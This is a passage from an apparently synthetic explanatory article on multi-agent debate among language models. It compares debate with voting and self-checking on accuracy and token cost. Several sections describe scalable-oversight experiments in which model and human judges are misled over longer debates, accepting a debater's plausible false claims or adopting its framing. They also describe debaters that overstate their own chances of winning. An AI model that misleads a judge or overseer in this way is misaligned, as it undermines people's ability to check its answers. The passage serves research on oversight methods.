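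Studies of human panels avoid that problem. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Pier and colleagues with panels modelled on those that assess grants for the US National Institutes of Health. Discussion made members of the same panel agree more, but different panels agree less. If discussion had led each panel towards the real merits of the applications, agreement between panels should have increased too. In another study, of 65 medical proposals, agreement between two panels was equally weak whether they discussed the proposals or just averaged their scores.

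The same check would work for agents on questions with no answer key. Several groups could debate a question separately, and the organiser could see whether their conclusions get closer to each other with each round. Agreement within a single group can't show whether separate groups would converge.

### Judges who read longer debates

A judge can choose the right side even if the debaters never agree, so conformity between debaters is less of a danger in judged debate. But the judge may become easier to mislead as the transcript grows.

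Two experiments from 2024 found that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, also reports a benefit when only the debaters had the text, but mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

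Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, varied the number of debate rounds. The model receives a question and a passage that gives either the true answer or a false one. One debater defends the passage's answer, the other defends the answer the model gives from memory, and a judge chooses between them. For example, one question asks in which year a census counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The true answer is 2006, and an altered passage gives a false year such as 1966 or 2106. The table shows the judge's accuracy after one, three and five rounds, on 300 questions with a true passage and 300 with an altered one.

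| Model | True passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 / 83.3 / 90.3 | 24.0 / 14.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 96.0 / 96.0 | 57.3 / 45.7 / 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7 / 94.7 / 97.0 | 26.3 / 21.7 / 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7 / 98.7 / 99.3 | 50.3 / 30.0 / 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 56.7 / 92.3 / 93.3 | 35.7 / 28.3 / 25.7 |

Longer debates made every judge more likely to rate the passage as true, which improved accuracy on true passages and reduced it on false ones. A judge that had become better at telling the two apart would have improved on both.

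Whether extra rounds are worthwhile therefore depends on how often the passages are wrong. For Claude Sonnet, going from one round to three gained 37 points on true passages and lost about 20 on altered ones, so three rounds were better than one unless nearly two-thirds or more of the passages were false. Going from three rounds to five gained less than a point and lost more than five, so three rounds were better than five if more than about one passage in nine was false.

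Longer debates reduced the judge's accuracy most when the errors were small. On the 60 questions with the slightest alterations, Sonnet's judge was right on 28 after one round, nine after three and two after five. On the 60 with the most blatant alterations, it was right on 34, 27 and 28. The debater defending the passage can quote it, while the opponent has only memory to rely on, which may explain why the judge accepts a plausible false year more often as the debate goes on. If the year is impossible, the opponent can point that out.

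Zhou and colleagues propose hiding the passage from the debater who challenges it, then checking the judge's verdict against a confidence score the model produced before the debate. If the judge rejects the passage, the system uses the model's answer from memory only when that confidence was high, and otherwise declines to answer. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on altered passages to 54.5% and kept it at 94.7% on true ones. With Sonnet, the system scored 69.8% overall, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary debate among three agents.

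#### How a single exchange can mislead a judge

A judge marking essays can go wrong even in a very short debate. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an Advocate described an essay's strengths, a Skeptic replied with its weaknesses, and a judge gave a score. In the full system, the judge also saw essays that people had already marked.

Model judges tend to avoid the ends of the scale, so the researchers looked at 2,474 scores in one set of essays where at least one human marker had given the highest or lowest mark. Without marked examples, debate raised the share of scores within one point of that mark from 42.4% to 57.5%. Marked examples alone helped more, raising the share to 75.3%, and adding debate brought it to 79.5%. In a second set, with only 67 such scores, debate without examples lowered the share from 75.9% to 63.8%.

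They then examined 173 scores on which the human markers roughly agreed and the full system was clearly wrong. The most common cause, in 56 cases, was that the judge had adopted the debate's framing of the essay. In another 30, it had accepted a false claim by one of the debaters. The system had marked the essay too low in 146 of the 173 cases. In 46 of these, placeholders for names and dates in the essays had misled it. The Skeptic always spoke last, which may explain some of the other 100.

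A judge can't rely on debaters' confidence to tell who is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen asked models to privately rate their chance of winning during three-round policy debates. The average rose with each round, from 72.9% at the start to about 83% by the last, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. It rose even when the models debated identical copies of themselves.

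A transcript can still help a judge who checks it. *Completing Missing Annotation* sends passages to people when the two agents still disagree after one exchange. These people were right 92.0% of the time when they saw the agents' final arguments, compared with 87.3% when they didn't, and they also agreed with one another more often. They could check each quoted sentence against the passage. When agents still disagree after one exchange, having a person decide seems better than running more rounds to reach agreement.

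### Which mistakes a longer debate corrects

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* suggests that a strong agent can correct weaker ones only if they can follow its solutions. Two of its teams combined the same GPT model, by far the strongest agent, with two weaker partners. The team with two Llama partners gained 4.4 points on school mathematics and 3.0 on MMLU, while the team with two Mistral partners lost 2.4 and 7.0. Llama alone solves 76% of the mathematics problems and Mistral 34%, so Llama could probably follow a correct solution when it saw one, while Mistral often could not.

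Whether debate helps also depends on the kind of question. In the study by Batra and colleagues, Qwen's gains came almost entirely from questions that require reasoning within an academic subject, where debate beat the first vote by about 15 points. On every other kind of question, debate gained nothing or did worse. An agent can check each step of a worked solution even if it could not have found the solution itself, but a claim about which year a village held a census has no steps to check.

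Being able to check an argument does not fully protect agents from error. On those same academic questions, debate also made Qwen 24 points more likely than reflection did to stay unanimous on a wrong first majority answer. Working that contains a hidden mistake can convince two agents as easily as correct working can. Asking each agent to find the first faulty line might help more than asking for an updated answer, but none of these experiments compared the two prompts.

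Debate produced the most agreement on questions with no right answer, where agreement can't be a correction. Qwen agents were unanimous more often after debate than after reflection, by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy. This is another reason to keep the agents' first answers.

A second or third round is most likely to correct an error when one agent has the right answer, the others can check its reasons, and an objection still needs a reply. This seems to have been the case in Zhou and colleagues' experiment when judges had a true passage. They often still doubted it after one round, but its defender had usually convinced them by the third. When the passage gave a false but plausible year, the debaters had no way to check it and needed a second source for the date.

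## What another round costs and what the same tokens could buy

Another round of debate can improve accuracy and still be a poor use of money. Agents use most of the round's tokens to read each other's replies.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose *n* agents debate a question of *q* tokens, and each reply is *m* tokens long. In the first round, each agent reads the question and writes a reply, so the round costs

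n(q + m)

In an exchange, each agent reads the question again, reads all *n* replies from the previous round (its own included), and writes a new reply. That costs

n(q + nm + m)

With three agents, a 200-token question and 400-token replies, the first round uses 3 × (200 + 400) = 1,800 tokens. Each later exchange uses 3 × (200 + 1,200 + 400) = 5,400, three times as many, because each agent writes the same amount but also reads all three replies from the previous round. The first round and two exchanges use 12,600 tokens in total, enough for 21 independent answers at 600 tokens each.

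These figures are for agents that see only the latest replies. Du and colleagues' code keeps the whole transcript in the prompt, so in the second exchange each agent reads six earlier replies instead of three. That exchange uses 9,000 tokens and brings the total to 16,200, as many as 27 independent answers would use. Each further exchange uses 3,600 more tokens than the one before. After 13 exchanges, the debate would have used 72,000 tokens if agents read only the latest replies, and 352,800 if they read the whole transcript.

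The number of tokens read also grows with the square of the number of agents. With eight agents, one exchange uses 30,400 tokens if every agent reads all eight replies, but 14,400 if each reads only its own reply and two others. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a small Qwen model worked on hard arithmetic and read two, four or all nine of their peers. Each extra peer added about 143 tokens per agent. Reading two peers instead of nine cut token use from 18,240 to 8,251 without lowering accuracy, which was 59.7% with two peers and 58.8% with nine.

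Token counts only roughly track cost, because providers usually charge less for input than for output. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the debate with two exchanges costs as much as 13 independent answers rather than 21. If input tokens were free, it would still cost as much as nine independent answers, because the agents write nine replies.

Caching further lowers the cost of reading. Many providers give a discount when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed, because they can reuse the stored computation. This helps most when the program keeps the whole transcript, because each agent's new prompt begins with its old one. Caching removes most of the difference in cost between the 16,200-token debate and the 12,600-token one. But the main cost of an exchange remains, because every agent still has to read the newest replies for the first time.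 Caching also makes voting cheaper, because all the voters read the same question.

An exchange also uses fewer tokens relative to independent answers when the question is long or the agents reason privately. If the agents debate a 20,000-token document, two exchanges use only slightly more tokens than nine independent answers, because agents answering independently would have to read the document too. If each agent thinks for 4,000 tokens but shares only its 400-token reply, one exchange uses about as many tokens as four independent answers, instead of nine. This saving disappears if the program also passes the thinking on to the other agents.

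### Nine answers each way

The formula suggests that debate uses two to three times as many tokens as a vote among the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* measured this directly by comparing a vote among nine independent answers with a debate in which three agents had two exchanges. The table gives averages over 23 small models.

| Task | Debate | Vote | Tokens used by debate, relative to voting |
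|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.5% | 90.6% | 2.3 times |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 91.0% | 3.4 times |
| MMLU | 76.5% | 76.8% | 3.5 times |
| Commonsense | 78.3% | 80.6% | 3.8 times |

Only the difference on commonsense questions is statistically significant. With biographies included, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting on average. It also took 1.6 times as long, because the nine voters could all work at once while the debaters had to wait for one another.

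On biographies, 64.6% of checkable claims were true with independent writing, compared with 55.6% with debate. This gap is less reliable than it looks because the researchers pooled claims from nine independent drafts but only three debated ones, so a few bad drafts would affect the independent score less.

Individual models varied more than the averages suggest. Mistral-7B scored 55% on GSM8K by debating and 40% by voting, while VibeThinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 59% on MMLU by debating and 69% by voting. Each score comes from 100 questions, so some of the variation is chance. Anyone who plans to use a particular model should test both methods on it.

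Teams of three different models scored about one point lower in debate than in a vote among nine answers from the same models. The clearest exception was a set of five-agent teams built from four models, with the weakest included twice. On MMLU, these teams scored 2.8 points higher in debate than in a vote among 15 answers. The researchers made many such comparisons, though, so one or two would probably favour debate by chance.

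### Letting agents check their own work

The same tokens could also be used to ask each agent to reconsider alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten agents either read one another's answers in two exchanges or revised their own answers twice without seeing anyone else's. Either way, the agents then voted. The paper's token counts seem to cover only the final round.

| Task and model | Debate | Checking alone | Debate tokens | Tokens when checking alone |
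|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower in all six comparisons, although neither of Llama's differences is statistically significant. The agents that checked alone used less than half as many tokens in every case.

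A control condition makes Qwen's arithmetic result look worse for debate. Agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising scored 63.2%, compared with 58.8% for agents that read their peers' work on the same problem. The unrelated reasoning may have reminded the agents of useful methods, but it is still hard to argue that the debating agents gained much from what their peers wrote.

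A single agent told to work carefully and verify its answer did even better for the tokens it used on some tasks. On the hard MMLU questions, one Qwen agent scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, the same score as ten agents checking alone. One Ministral agent scored 70.0%, the best result for that model. The researchers conclude that a single agent of this kind does about as well as debate or better, but on hard arithmetic the single Qwen agent scored 43.5%, about 15 points below debate. The single agents were allowed to write ten times as much but stopped long before that limit, so their gains may come more from the different prompt than from the extra room.

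### Tokens spent reading are lost to reasoning

A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and it includes both the prompt and the reply. If the window is nearly full of other agents' messages, there is little room left to work on the problem. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, built a theory of debate around this limit. The room left for reasoning is

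g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where *W* is the size of the window and *c* is a small fixed overhead. They then measured how accurate a single agent is when it may write only *g* tokens. Accuracy is close to zero when a solution doesn't fit, rises steeply around the length of a typical solution, and then levels off:

accuracy = p × gᵏ / (gᵏ + g₀ᵏ)

Here *p* is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, *g*₀ is the room at which it reaches half of that, and *k* sets how steep the rise is. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, *p* is 87.4%, *g*₀ is 256 tokens and *k* is 6.9. Questions average 128 tokens, messages take 320, and the overhead is 64. In a window of 2,500 tokens, the formulas give these results for an agent that has to read all of its peers:

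| Agents in the debate | Room left for reasoning | Predicted accuracy of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,308 tokens | 87% |
| 5 | 1,028 tokens | 87% |
| 7 | 388 tokens | 83% |
| 8 | 68 tokens | Close to 0% |

A debate among five agents loses nothing, because each agent still has 1,028 tokens, far more than a solution needs, but adding an eighth agent ruins the debate. In a vote, each agent would have 2,308 tokens regardless of how many took part.

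With the same number of agents, debate does better only if reading peers' messages raises an agent's accuracy by more than the lost room lowers it. In the seven-agent case, the loss is 4.7 points, so the messages would have to raise the agent's maximum accuracy by about five points. When Nguyen and colleagues tested agents with plenty of room, reading one peer's message raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, but lowered Qwen's by 2.0 and 3.8.

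The study compared debates of one exchange with independent votes. It tested five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and groups of two to eight. Voting matched or beat debate in 915 of the 980 settings, or 93%. Voting was significantly better in 57% of all settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The comparison favored debate in one respect, because each debater wrote twice and each voter once.

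The 93% still makes debate look worse than it is, because nobody would choose many of the settings tested. Averaged over all settings, voting scored 69.3% and debate 55.0%. With the group size that suited debate best in each window, voting scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%. Most of the gap therefore came from putting too many agents into too small a window.

The gap between voting and debate also depends on the window, as the theory predicts. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by 42 points, or by 13.7 if we exclude settings where debaters had hit the 64-token minimum allowance. When the window is large, losing a few thousand tokens of room hardly reduces accuracy, and both methods approach the same limit. For Qwen on GSM8K, the difference was under one point at 6,000 tokens and above. At 32,000 tokens, debate scored 93.9% and voting 93.7%.

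Current models have much larger windows than these, so a short debate among agents that write brief replies will rarely run into this problem. The theory predicts no loss of accuracy when each agent's reading leaves its room for reasoning untouched, though the reading still costs money.

#### When the transcript no longer fits

Models that reason at length can still fill a large context window. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, three agents could each think for about 41,000 tokens per turn, and by the third round their prompts took up 100,000 to 112,000 tokens of a 131,000-token window. With smaller windows, one Qwen model returned empty answers 93% to 100% of the time in the final round of seven-agent debates on three of the tasks.

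In one of the researchers' main comparisons, debate initially trailed voting by 1.8 points. After they used larger windows to rerun the debates affected by these empty answers, the difference was 0.06 points.

A different limit favored debate on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where debate at first led voting by 3.2 points. Eight of the reasoning models could use only 4,096 tokens for thinking, and many of their independent answers broke off before reaching a conclusion. Debaters were less affected because they could build on their peers' answers and finish sooner. With the full thinking allowance, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

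*The Cost of Consensus* reports a similar problem with Ministral on hard MMLU questions. When agents were limited to 350 tokens, 82% of the debaters' final replies had no readable answer, and debate scored 26.3 points below checking alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points. Ignoring such limits can therefore distort a comparison by more than debate is likely to help.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* recommends a context window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the tokens allowed per turn. For three agents, three rounds and 41,000 tokens per turn, that is about 369,000 tokens. The window could be far smaller if agents passed on only their final replies and not their thinking.

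### Comparisons that favour debate

Two studies that also tried to hold the budget equal found that debate did better. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Voting reached at most 68.7%, with ten answers. Debate reached 70.0% with four agents and two rounds, which probably means one exchange.

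Much of the disagreement with the other studies comes from how Wunderlich and colleagues counted the budget. They estimated running time from the number of operations and the time needed to move the model's weights out of memory. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it normally has to fetch its weights again for every token it writes, so reading adds little to the estimate. The four debaters also wrote only eight replies, compared with the voters' ten. If we count all tokens equally and use the lengths from the earlier example, the same debate would use as many tokens as almost 19 independent answers.

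For someone with their own hardware, running time is a sensible measure and closer to the real cost than a token count. But an estimate of running time can miss the time saved by generating many answers at once. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* timed real runs and found that debate was the slower method.

The 1.3-point lead may also be partly luck, because it amounts to 13 questions in 1,000 and Wunderlich and colleagues compared the highest scores from many configurations. Adding rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more agents, so the result supports one exchange among several agents rather than a long debate.

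*MADIAVE* (2025) is better evidence for longer debates. Its agents infer product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. With GPT-4o and ten model calls for each method, two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for a vote and 85.7% for a single answer. Five agents debating for two rounds scored 86.2%, so the longer debate did better than the larger one. However, the methods didn't necessarily use the same number of tokens, even though they made the same number of calls.

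| Study | What both methods had in equal amounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | Generated answers | A tie on three tasks, voting ahead on one |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Agents and rounds | Checking alone ahead in all six comparisons |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Window and number of agents | Voting level or ahead in 93% of settings |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | Debate ahead by 1.3 points |
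| *MADIAVE* | Model calls | Debate ahead by 1.2 points |

None of these studies gave voting as many total tokens as debate. Doing so would probably help voting less than the tokens needed for 21 answers would suggest, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.56 between Qwen's errors on MMLU-Pro. By the usual formula for correlated votes, nine such answers are equivalent to 1.64 independent ones and 21 are equivalent to 1.72, so the extra 12 add almost nothing. Wunderlich and colleagues likewise found that voting stopped improving at around ten answers.

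This is the best argument for spending some money on interaction, though not necessarily on debate. In the same experiments, a method called *mixture-of-agents* scored 71.4%, ahead of both. In this method, several copies of the model propose answers, further copies combine them over one or more layers, and a final copy writes a single answer. Each layer reads only the previous one's output, so the prompts don't keep growing.

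Wunderlich and colleagues found that one answer from a larger model could be a better use of computation than many from a smaller one. They also found that extra computation helped most on difficult questions. At 15 to 20 times the cost of a single answer, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones, averaged over all the methods. Answering easy questions only once therefore saves money that can be spent on hard ones.

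### When to pay for the next exchange

Let *g* be the expected gain in accuracy from another exchange, net of any right answers it spoils. Let *V* be the value of a correct answer and *C* the cost of the exchange. The exchange is worth running if

gV − C > 0

and if *gV* − *C* is also larger than the net gain from the best other use of the money.

At invented prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each exchange among the three agents described at the start costs 2.25 cents, because together they read 4,200 tokens and write 1,200. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that in mixed teams, the first exchange raised accuracy by 2.6 points and the second by another 0.2. If a correct answer is worth $5, those gains are worth 13 cents and 1 cent per question.

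| Use of the money | Gain in accuracy | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 2.6 points | 13.0 cents | 2.25 cents | 10.75 cents |
| Second exchange | 0.2 points | 1.0 cent | 2.25 cents | −1.25 cents |
| Six more independent answers | About 3.8 points | 19.0 cents | 2.7 cents | 16.3 cents |

The first exchange is easily worth its cost, but spending the same money on extra answers is better value. The gain from extra answers is a rough estimate. Two exchanges scored 2.8 points higher than a vote among three answers, and in the study's larger set of mixed teams, votes among nine answers scored about one point higher than two exchanges. The second exchange would be worth its cost only if a correct answer were worth more than $11.25.

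The decision can change if the program first checks whether the agents agree. Suppose they agree on four-fifths of the questions, and an exchange would change nothing there. The whole gain then comes from the remaining fifth, where it averages 13 points per question. An exchange on one of those questions is worth 65 cents and still costs 2.25. More votes would also be most useful on disputed questions, so the comparison has to use each method's gain on those questions alone.

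The gain for a particular question is hard to know in advance. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to predict it from three initial votes. This method could identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where it would help. Debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The average gain on a sample of similar questions is usually the best estimate available.

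On a policy question, the time spent reading another exchange may cost more than the model's fees. An exchange among three agents adds about 900 words. A reader who earns $30 an hour and finishes them in four minutes spends $2 of working time, nearly 90 times what the tokens cost. If a new objection would be worth $20 to that reader, the exchange needs roughly a one-in-ten chance of producing one to justify the reading time. It also has to be more useful than looking up a fact on which the agents disagree, or asking one agent for the strongest argument nobody has made, since that answer takes a third as long to read.
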